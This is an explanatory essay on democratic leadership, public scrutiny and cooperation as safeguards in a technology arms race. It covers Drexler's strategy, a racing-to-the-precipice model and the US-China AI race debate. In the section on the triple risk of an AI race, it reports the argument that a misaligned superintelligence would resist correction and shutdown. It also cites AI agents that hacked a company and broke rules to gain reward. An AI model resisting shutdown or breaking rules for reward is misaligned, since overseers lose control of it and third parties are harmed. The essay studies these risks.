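# Democratic leadership, public scrutiny and international cooperation as safeguards against an arms race in transformative technology

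## What is the strategy, and where does it come from?

Some technologies could give whoever masters them first a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons presented governments with this prospect, and since the 1980s writers on technology have raised it for molecular nanotechnology (the proposed manufacture of objects atom by atom) and artificial intelligence (AI). One long-standing proposal for getting through such a breakthrough is that democracies should achieve it first, public scrutiny and a free press should keep them from abusing the power they gain, and international cooperation should keep the competition from turning into a hostile arms race.

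The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed this strategy in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers that made the word "nanotechnology" famous. Most of the book covers what molecular machines could do for medicine, manufacturing and spaceflight, but Chapters 11 and 12, "Engines of Destruction" and "Strategies and Survival", discuss who would control them. Drexler also co-founded the Foresight Institute, which says it began in the spring of 1986, alongside the book, to pursue strategies for securing the benefits of these technologies while avoiding accidents and misuse.

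### The basic terms

A *transformative technology* is one that could change the balance of power or the conditions of life as much as industrialisation did. Steam power, for example, allowed countries with railways, steamships and machine tools to equip and move armies on a scale that other countries could not match. Drexler claimed that nanotechnology would be transformative in this sense. An abstract of *Engines of Creation 2.0*, his updated 2006 edition, compares nanotechnology's likely impact with that of antibiotics, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons.

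Drexler uses *leading force* to mean the organisation, government or group of governments that makes the breakthrough first. For the atomic bomb, this was the United States, working with Britain and Canada. It could also be a private company.

A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower or disarm all rivals. A country would have one if it could disable every enemy missile, warship and command post in one afternoon, at little risk to itself. Being the first to develop a powerful technology is not enough to give a country this advantage. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had few at the start, and it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building its own bomb.

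An *arms race* is a competition in which each side builds up military capability because it fears what the other is building. Before the First World War, Germany expanded its battle fleet, Britain saw a threat to its sea routes and built faster, and Germany built more in response. Friendly competition, such as the rivalry between Boeing and Airbus, can be just as intense, but neither side expects to use force against the other.

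There is disagreement about whether today's competition in AI is an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argued that there was no AI arms race, but that believing in one was dangerous because competitors who think they are racing may skimp on testing and field unsafe systems. Official language has since moved closer to that of an arms race. In January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute.

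The *security dilemma* is the situation in which steps one state takes for its own defence make others less secure, so that they respond in kind. Suppose neither of two neighbouring countries wants a war, but one puts more troops on its border because it fears invasion. The other sees troops that could invade, so it sends its own, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the standard treatment of the idea. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) restates Jervis's point that states whose goals are fundamentally compatible can still end up in competition and at war.

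Jervis also asked when states can escape. Using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, he found cooperation more likely under these conditions:

- being exploited costs little, and exploiting the other side gains little;
- mutual cooperation pays well, and mutual conflict costs a great deal;
- each side expects the other to cooperate.

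A technology that promises a decisive advantage fails the first condition badly. If one side trusts the other and is betrayed, it could permanently lose its independence, while the betrayer could become permanently safe. There is more hope of meeting the second condition, at least if both sides believe an uncontrolled race could end in disaster for everyone. Drexler does not use this model, but much of his argument is about how to live with the failure of the first condition while making the third a little more likely to hold.

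### Why coming first could matter so much

The technical starting point was Drexler's 1981 paper *Molecular Engineering*, in which he argued that the ability to design protein molecules would open a path to machines that could position reactive groups of atoms precisely. By 1986 he had generalised this to the "assembler", a molecular machine that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, from common raw materials.

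A factory becomes a strategic problem when it can copy itself. Drexler asked his readers to imagine a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, with each copy then doing the same. In ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, the population would double 36 times, reaching about 69 billion. In a full day it would double 86 times, growing by a factor of nearly 10 to the power of 26. Limits on materials, energy and waste heat would stop any real system much sooner. Still, a force that started a day ahead of its rival could reach those limits and have an arsenal while the rival had almost nothing.

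Drexler's argument also covers artificial intelligence. He expected automated engineering systems to design new hardware far faster than human engineers, which would shorten the time from a laboratory breakthrough to a usable weapon. He also treated advanced AI itself as a source of strategic surprise, and chapter 12 repeatedly names the two technologies together.

He also feared accidents, such as replicators that escape control and consume the living world, which he called the "gray goo" problem. He was at least as worried about governments. Past rulers, however brutal, needed people to farm, work in factories and fight. A state with assemblers and advanced AI might need none of them, and it could watch or kill them cheaply. The leading force could therefore be a danger to its own citizens as well as to foreigners. A strategy that only ensures the right country gets the breakthrough does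 not address the danger to that country's own citizens.

### The courses Drexler rejects

Chapter 12 proceeds by elimination. Drexler goes through seven things that people might do about the danger and finds each of them insufficient.

The first option is personal restraint, in which researchers refuse to work on dangerous capabilities. Some would refuse, but the world has many scientists and they disagree with one another, so others would carry on. Refusing would therefore change who makes the discovery and perhaps when.

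He thinks a local ban, enforced by a city, a country or even an alliance, is worse, though it looks stronger. Popular movements can stop research only where the people hold power, so at most they could take the democracies out of the race and leave a more repressive state in the lead. He rejects the comparison with nuclear disarmament. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot police it, so a disarmed population could still hope to resist an occupier. He thinks neither pacifists nor guerrillas could hope to resist a state with assemblers and advanced AI.

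Drexler thought a ban covering everyone was more promising in principle but would probably fail for two reasons. First, negotiators would find no natural place to draw the line, because biochemistry develops into nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does into AI, and each step brings medical, commercial or military benefits. Nuclear weapons are easier to define in a treaty because they need particular isotopes of rare metals. Second, he doubted that inspectors could ever find a microscopic replicator or a piece of software, a claim disputed in later proposals for monitoring AI hardware.

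Drexler argues that if states will not agree to stop, a strong power could not force them to by bombing alone, because the work is too easy to hide. The enforcer would have to conquer and occupy hostile countries that have nuclear weapons of their own. Even if it succeeded, the world would then depend on a single conqueror, with great technical resources and a proven readiness to use force, to suppress its own research and monitor everyone else's forever.

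The opposite of stopping is for the democracies to develop the technology as fast as they can, alone and in secret, and reveal it only when it is finished. Drexler doubted that they could keep such a secret, since the project would involve too many people for too many years. Soviet intelligence would hear of it and assume the worst. Soviet leaders who expected to be helpless in a few years might then launch a *preventive attack*, striking while they still could. This is an acute form of the security dilemma, because the programme meant to make the democracies safe would give their opponent a reason to start a war.

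Drexler doubted that a balance of power could avoid both extremes. The United States and the Soviet Union had kept a rough peace for four decades while each was ahead in some weapons and behind in others. He thought this worked because a lag of several years in one technology was not decisive. With fast replicators or advanced AI, he wrote, a lag of a single day might be fatal. This part of his argument depends almost entirely on the speed of the breakthrough. If the change takes years, with rivals close behind at every stage, the old kind of balance looks much more plausible than he allows.

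Drexler was most sympathetic to cooperative development. If the two blocs shared tools and results, neither would fall behind. He thought this might be easier to arrange than arms control, in which each side tries to hinder the other and diplomats fight over the meaning of words. Engineers on a joint project share a goal and a technical language, and the Americans and Soviets had already flown a joint space mission in 1975. But he did not think cooperation was a complete answer. He pointed out that two gunmen with weapons drawn are evenly matched, yet whoever fires first can remove the threat. Joint development could leave both blocs with terrible weapons and no defence against them, and it would do nothing about third countries, amateurs or accidents.

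An argument of this kind depends on its list of rejected alternatives, and the cases against them are not equally secure. The case against personal restraint assumes only that one capable group would carry on. The case against a local ban also assumes that a hostile state is close enough behind to take the lead. The cases against a worldwide ban and a balance of power rest on forecasts about how easy the technology would be to hide and how quickly it would arrive. Someone who rejects those two forecasts can accept most of what Drexler wrote about politics and still reach a different conclusion.

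### The two-part strategy

Drexler rejects restraint, targeted delay, international agreements, strength and cooperation as strategies on their own, but keeps them as parts of a larger plan. The plan is meant to allow time to develop what he called active shields, automated defences that protect but cannot be used for attack. He asks activists to press for delaying particular dangerous steps until defences are ready, rather than trying to halt the field.

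The first part of Drexler's plan is for the democracies to keep a lead large enough to let them proceed with caution. The lead is meant to give them time for testing, containment, and building institutions fit to handle the breakthrough, so he was not calling for a race. A leader with a rival close behind might panic and skip these steps. A narrow lead is therefore inadequate, and a lead of any size gives none of the safety he promises unless its holder is willing to use the time for caution.

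The second part concerns hostile powers. The democracies should keep the initiative while presenting as little threat as they can. Drexler admits that these aims conflict, since others fear the power that is ahead, and he had already ruled out giving up the lead. He proposes that the bodies in charge of the technology be stable, with objectives so hard to change that a new government could not easily turn them to conquest. They should be as open as their mission permits, although he would keep the technical details of the first assemblers secret. They should also offer the Soviet Union a role. The offer would give some evidence of good intentions even if Moscow refused it, and accepting it would give Moscow a public stake in the result.

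He adds the condition that the democracies must not threaten any government's control of its own territory. He reasons that if they are strong and keep to this condition, opponents will see nothing to gain by attacking. This is a demanding condition, because the leading force would have the means to overthrow dictatorships and would have to promise credibly to leave them in place. It is also hard to reconcile with any plan to use the lead to set terms for other countries.

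The plan probably reduces some of the fear that makes an all-out secret effort so dangerous. Openness and stable institutions change what a rival can reasonably believe about the leader's intentions. They do much less about its capabilities, and a cautious rival plans for both because governments and their aims change. Drexler claims only that opponents might have "a measure of confidence" in such institutions.

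### Public scrutiny and the free press

Drexler's plan deliberately puts the most powerful technology in the world in a few hands. He relied on public scrutiny and a free press to prevent abuse, which is a large part of why he wanted democracies to control it. Officials in a dictatorship answer to nobody outside the ruling circle, while those in a democracy face elections, courts, a legislature that controls their budget, and journalists who can publish what they would rather hide. To abuse the technology, they would have to get past all of these checks, or enough of them.

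Drexler opposed local bans because public pressure works only where the people hold power, so it cannot stop research worldwide. But it can restrain a leading force that is a democracy, as the plan requires, because the public there can put pressure on the programme that is ahead.

Citizens and journalists can restrain a programme only if they can tell what it is doing and whether the experts' claims about it are true. Drexler devoted two further chapters to this difficulty. One proposes "fact forums", court-like procedures in which opposing experts would argue a technical question before a neutral referee, who would record what they agreed on and what remained uncertain. Elected bodies would still decide policy. The other chapter describes a system of linked electronic publishing that would let readers of a disputed claim immediately see the best criticism of it.

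Twenty years later, Drexler was disappointed. In the letter that opens the 2006 edition, he wrote that institutions for judging facts had lagged far behind "mass media that treat dispute as a sport". The World Wide Web had arrived and grown enormously but still lacked the feature he had thought crucial, so it spread knowledge and nonsense almost equally.

His main example was his own field. Popular culture had turned the self-replicating machines in his book into swarms of "nanobots" that eat the world. Scientists who worked on coatings and particles did not want to be associated with this image and dismissed the whole subject as nonsense. When the United States launched its multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, the organisers, by his account, invited no speaker and spent no money on molecular manufacturing. A committee of the National Research Council, acting on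 instructions from Congress, did not review the technical case until 2006. It reported that the performance of such systems could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence, and it called for experiments.

This is one side of a bitter quarrel. Drexler's chief opponent, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, believed that Drexler's molecular machines were impossible. The episode counts against the plan whichever of them was right about the physics. A free press and an open scientific community gave the subject plenty of attention, but two decades passed before a public body examined the technical question carefully.

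### What has dated

Drexler wrote for a world of two blocs and addressed his reassurances to Moscow. By 2006, as he noted in the same letter, the Soviet Union had fallen, China was emerging as a power, and the United States was the unchallenged military power. That last point is now out of date too. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection of papers about competition, mainly between the United States and China, and about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

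In 1986 Drexler wrote that the democracies led in software and biotechnology and that he saw no reason why they should lose that lead. Few people would now say this so confidently. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, finds that the measures of AI strength are mixed but point to an American lead, and warns that carefully chosen statistics can support any story. It also notes that profit drives AI development. Drexler's definition of a leading force can include companies, but his two-part strategy assumes a leader that will give up some speed for caution, and a company with competitors and shareholders has strong reasons not to.

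Nanotechnology did not come first, and the word's meaning has changed. According to notes by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015) on a conversation with Drexler, it now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science. Drexler also changed his design. By 2006 he saw "simply no need" for tiny self-replicating machines and described factories of desktop size and larger, in which 10 kilograms of factory would make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less.

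That revision affects the argument about balance. If such a factory could build a copy of itself in three hours, eight doublings in a day would turn 10 kilograms of machinery into about 2.5 tonnes. That growth is startling, but it is much slower than that of a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a rival one day behind would hardly have lost.

AI was the technology that arrived, though in 2006 Drexler could still write that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas". His own research has since moved towards AI, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Eric Drexler* describes his recent work as focused on its risks. Parts of his 1986 argument apply with little change because he wrote them with AI in mind, including the points that no line separates ordinary computing from dangerous AI and that software is hard to find. His claim that a single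 day's lag might be fatal is harder to apply. He made it about advanced AI too, but he based the arithmetic on machines that build their own successors out of common raw materials. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, runs on specialised chips that take factories months to make. A lead in software could still grow quickly if AI systems came to do most of the work of improving AI, but running more copies of a model would require more chips.

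## How does friendly competition turn into a hostile arms race?

In his 1986 plan, Drexler assumed an enemy, the Soviet Union. By 1991 the Eastern bloc was breaking up, and Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit considered a case that looks much safer, in which all the leading countries are democracies and allies. In a scenario in Chapter 13 of their book *Unbounding the Future*, Japan, Europe and the United States start out arguing about trade and end up preparing to strike one another.

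### An arms race among allies

The chapter's four scenarios are meant as pictures of possible worlds, not predictions. All four start from what most people expected in 1991. In the arms race scenario, alliances loosen as the Soviet threat fades, trade friction grows, and several centres of technology reach roughly the same level.

Japan takes the lead because it has invested more in long-range civilian research. Europe, strong in chemistry, comes second and has turned inward. The United States trails, and its public blames foreigners, especially the Japanese. A government-funded Japanese laboratory, working with large companies, builds the first device for positioning molecules. Because relations are already tense, the laboratory invites no foreign researchers, and a series of committees then makes the exclusion official. Japan announces its results with pride and treats the method as proprietary.

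The secrecy delays hardly anyone, because once funders know that such a device works, even cautious ones pay for their own. A French laboratory soon succeeds with a somewhat different method, and Europe keeps the details secret, citing competitiveness. The United States follows a year later with Department of Defense funding. So far, everyone's actions would seem normal in an ordinary trade dispute.

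Then military planners take an interest. Their war games leave them shaken, because they keep finding ways for a country with better technology to disable all its opponents safely, in some cases without killing anyone. They can imagine defences, but none that would be ready in time. Quarrels over trade in older goods spoil the great powers' cooperation on the new technology, even though none of them seems especially hostile and they have been at peace with one another for years. The technology arrives as a set of secret weapons programmes, each quietly aiming to use its weapons first. The scenario breaks off in mid-sentence, with negotiations and weapons development advancing at about the same pace.

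Two of the other scenarios also end in ruin. In one, everybody is enthusiastic, laboratories and hobby shops develop the technology without restraint, and a careless military research group builds a replicator that eats everything. The writers call this absurd, since critics in a free society will always publicise the dangers. In the other, environmentalists, unions, threatened industries and disarmament groups turn the democracies against nanotechnology, and legislatures pass laws to suppress it. The laws stop only open research. Governments have by then heard for years about the technology's military potential, and none can be sure that the others have stopped, so they set up secret programmes. A ban that nobody can verify thus leads to much the same secrecy as a trade war. The allies keep cooperating only in the fourth scenario.

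The forecast about Japan turned out to be wrong. Japan's economy stagnated through the 1990s, and nobody built an assembler. But the story would work as well with a different ally in the lead.

### What drives the slide

In the scenario, the shift toward hostility begins with commercial secrecy. It is normal for a company to hide a process from competitors, but an outsider cannot tell a commercial secret from a military one, so a cautious government will plan for the worse possibility. Joint research would have let each country see what the others were doing. Japan's decision to exclude foreigners prevents this, and the head start it gains lasts only until the French succeed.

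Military planners judge capabilities more than intentions, because a friendly government may not last. This is tolerable with most technologies, because a car industry needs years and a lot of money to become a tank industry. But an assembler that makes medical instruments could make weapons almost at once, so its owner becomes a military threat by succeeding in business, even without deciding to arm.

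If the side that attacks first can win easily, the security dilemma worsens. Even peaceful countries then have a reason to prepare an attack, and waiting for better information may be fatal.

The shared Soviet threat had kept such worries down by giving all three a strong reason to set aside their disputes over cars and computer chips. In the scenario, that reason disappears just as the technology arrives.

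The physicist Mark Gubrud, writing at the University of Maryland in the late 1990s, argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that an arms race could start even without the trade quarrels. In his view, it is enough for countries to have separate armed forces within reach of each other. Molecular manufacturing would let countries multiply their arsenals at very low cost, and he doubted that many would choose to hold back for long. One country would build up slowly and cautiously, others would notice and respond, and soon they would all be doubling the threat they posed. Once large forces were in close contact at sea and in space, the first to shoot would have the advantage.

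Gubrud also thought the technology would weaken the ties that keep rich countries friendly. If every country could make what it needed from local materials, world trade would shrink, and so would countries' common interest in stability. Similarly, in the 1991 scenario, Japan hopes the new machines will free it from foreign food, raw materials and politics. The same machines would open the oceans, Antarctica and space to large-scale exploitation, and Gubrud thought rival claims to these places were the issue most likely to set democracies against each other.

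Unlike Drexler, who feared that a one-day lag could be fatal, Gubrud thought no country was likely to gain a decisive lead, because nuclear weapons would keep deterring attack until the new systems were very refined, and elected leaders would balk at disarming a large country that had not provoked them. He expected several powers to develop the technology at about the same time, and he saw that rough equality as the danger.

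None of this is evidence that allies actually become hostile. Two of the causes in the 1991 scenario, the loss of a common enemy and friction over trade, were present through the 1990s, yet Japan, Europe and the United States stayed allies. But the technology that was supposed to make a first strike attractive never appeared, so the full combination of causes has not been tested.

### A model of racing and safety

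Competition can also do harm without weapons if the competitors hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They had AI in mind but meant the model to apply to any race with a large prize for coming first.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by an amount *D*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the higher score wins. The probability of avoiding disaster is then the winner's *s*, whatever precautions the loser took. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with enmity 0 values either side's safe win equally,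 while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

To find what the leader will do, look at the choice facing the team behind. If the leader picks safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*. Suppose it holds back. The leader wins, its system is safe with probability *s*, and the trailing team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). If the trailing team instead cuts just enough to win, it can expect about *s* − *D*, which is now its own chance of avoiding disaster. Cutting pays when

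*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to *D*/*e* without tempting the other team to undercut it. With more precaution it would lose the race, and with less it would take unnecessary risks. So it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

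If *D* is 0.2, the lead is worth as much as a team would gain by dropping a fifth of all possible precautions. At enmity 1, the leader's safety is then 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At enmity 0.4, its safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. At enmity 0.2, its safety is 1, the maximum, and there is no risk of disaster.

In the middle case, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the trailing team could expect a payoff of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 by holding back and almost 0.6 by cutting corners, so it would cut corners. If the leader lowers its safety level to 0.5, both choices are worth 0.3, and the trailing team no longer gains by cutting corners.

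The lead and the enmity affect the risk only through their ratio. Starting from a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, either doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the risk from 80% to 60%. Extending a lead can even increase the risk if it makes the rival more hostile. If a team doubled its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by methods that raised its rival's enmity from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 50%. The model gives every team the same enmity, but in the derivation only the trailing team's enmity matters, so a leader cannot make itself safe through its own goodwill and needs the team behind it to be able to accept losing.

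A country that expects the winner to conquer it has an enmity close to 1 in this sense, even if it has little dislike for the winner's people. Enmity among the three allies in the 1991 scenario could have risen from near 0.2 to near 1 without any change in who was ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens with more teams, and with less information. Here each team's capability falls at random somewhere between 0 and a maximum, and a high maximum means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

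| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger because the average gap in capability between the best two shrinks. In this example, the gap falls from about 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner will probably be good enough not to need shortcuts.

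Less intuitively, ignorance is never more dangerous in this model than private or public knowledge of teams' capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a reason to cut precautions. Without that knowledge, it sees only a small chance that any particular cut will change who wins, and it bears the added risk even when it would have won anyway. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the model's parameters, and the order can reverse when enmity is low and skill matters little.

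This is a problem for a strategy that relies on openness, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because the information in the model is about each team's progress. Openness about aims and methods might reduce enmity, which always lowers the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The model omits uncertain information, enmity that differs between pairs of teams, and the way a race unfolds over time. It also excludes enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's victory. The teams cannot make binding agreements, spy on each other or attack each other, and precautions always slow them down. If buyers and generals refuse to use unreliable systems, some precautions will help a team win, and the pressure to cut them will be weaker than the formula implies. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The useful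 part is the relation between lead and enmity, which seems likely to hold in more complicated models.

Two later analyses model states directly. RAND, an American research organisation, has analysed the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) started from competition between players and then added dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). With those dangers included, conditions for cooperation could appear. That fits Jervis's condition that mutual conflict must greatly harm both sides.

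### Three dangers of a race to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply worries of this kind to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They think superintelligence could quickly follow AGI, and they see three dangers in the race: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, and humans could lose control of the AI.

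They say least about the risk of losing. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. This alone is a weak argument against racing, because a government that fears defeat may decide to race harder. The argument is persuasive only if the rival is not yet racing, so much of their case depends on what China is actually doing.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up military AI and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and that some nuclear powers might hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate, is a precedent. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI is harder to measure, so two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win. Another fear is that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work, and so cancel its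 nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues answer that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch their own weapons.

The most direct route to war is a preventive attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the development of AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

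In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let the balance of power shift against it. A country might feel similar pressure if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed and it seemed there were only a few weeks to act. An AI race would also add to the existing danger of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about what AGI will be like may strengthen the pressure to act early, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is vague.

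Rendall and colleagues consider the third danger new and potentially the worst. Building powerful AI without regard to safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race leaves less time, money and people for research on control. It also makes the two countries less willing to cooperate on that research. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals would resist correction, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off, but they do not claim that this will happen. They cite the investigations into the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems already break rules to get a reward.

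One reply is that these risks are a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to "cash in" part of it for safety work at the critical moment. This is close to Drexler's case for a wide lead, and the racing model partly supports it. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not start a preventive war while it was falling behind, and that the United States could later intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. They add that he assumed an American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States.

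These objections count most strongly against a plan that depends on the leader's good sense, and give less reason to think restraint would work. Rendall and colleagues concede that any limit on development would need monitoring that states might refuse, and that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. They put more hope in safety research. No country gains if its rival loses control, so a country that finds a solution has reason to give it away. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

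Much of the danger of war depends on what leaders believe. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the relevant belief the "dominance doctrine". It holds that AI will take over improving AI, after which even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Whoever is ahead then uses that lead to build weapons and easily disarms everyone else. The doctrine also assumes that they keep control of their own AI. Someone who accepts everything except that assumption expects human extinction, or at least a permanent loss of power to AI.

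A government that holds the dominance doctrine has a strong motive to race and an equally strong motive to attack a rival that seems about to win, while a government that sees AI as useful software has neither motive. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concluded from RAND's work on preventive attack that people who advise governments face a dilemma. If they convince leaders that powerful AI is coming, they may make war more likely, but if they keep quiet, they leave those leaders unprepared. Rendall and colleagues run into the same problem, since the disbelief that makes a preventive war less likely also leads states to neglect the danger of losing control.

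### Is there a race, or a story about one?

American and Chinese companies compete in AI, but people disagree about whether the two states are racing towards a decisive advantage, and whether Americans who say so are helping to cause such a race.

American official language leaves little doubt that the United States, at least, sees itself in a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by placing the United States in a race for "global dominance". In September 2026 the *New York Times* quoted the president as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

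China's position is less clear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, argues that Americans have projected their own aims onto China. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state-led AGI project would probably require. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington has even let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

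The claim that the US is in a race with China has been useful to the people making it. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every proposal. The claim could still be true, since a company can profit from a correct warning, and Transformer accepts that some of the advocates are sincere.

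There is also evidence of Chinese ambition. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A commentary published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese laboratories as doggedly pursuing American ones and well placed to follow closely if one of those reached superintelligence. Low spending is ambiguous evidence, since American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. The five-year plan is ambiguous too, because a government would publish much the same plan if it had a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

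The two sceptical accounts are less independent than they look. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues rely on that paper and Ó hÉigeartaigh's other work for much of their case. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported some of the institutions that shaped the Biden administration's policy towards China. That interest would, if anything, bias Transformer against the article's argument.

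Part of the disagreement comes from the word "race". RAND (2026) divides the competition into five races, including one to develop AGI, one to use AI in military power and one to adopt it across the economy. A country could be moving quickly in one and slowly in another, and much of the evidence is consistent with American firms pursuing AGI while Beijing cares more about adoption. The Lowy Institute's commentator doubts that there is a finishing line, pointing out that the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself either. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by diplomats, scholars and former ministers that question the arms-race comparison on several other grounds.

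Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because telling it might make it true. This is plausible, since if American leaders say they are racing for dominance, Chinese leaders have reason to fear the result, and the enmity in the racing model rises before the technology itself has changed. Direct evidence is more limited. Transformer reports that, at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the AI Action Plan made life very hard for those in China arguing for safety measures. This is one person's account, but it describes the kind of effect the theory predicts.

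The same reasoning applies in Washington. An American planner who judges China by its capabilities will see several Chinese laboratories close behind and may prepare for a race, whatever Beijing writes in its plans.

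## Does it matter whether a democracy gets there first?

Drexler wanted democracies to lead because their citizens could restrain them. The current case for a democratic lead in AI is also about how the leader would treat other countries. It has three premises:

1. Some country or company will build very powerful AI before the others.
2. Whoever does so may be able to dominate everyone else.
3. A democracy is less likely than an autocracy to abuse that position, at home or abroad.

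If all three are true, people who value freedom have good reason to hope that a democracy wins. That does not mean a democracy should race, because racing could do more harm than a rival's victory would.

### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known recent version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself. If anything he feared the opposite, since AI could improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats want. He therefore thinks democracies should have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He defines "powerful AI" as systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

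Amodei's plan is an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use its lead to build military superiority, which he calls the stick. The carrot would be a share in the benefits of AI for any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei hopes that a temporary lead could become a lasting one. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

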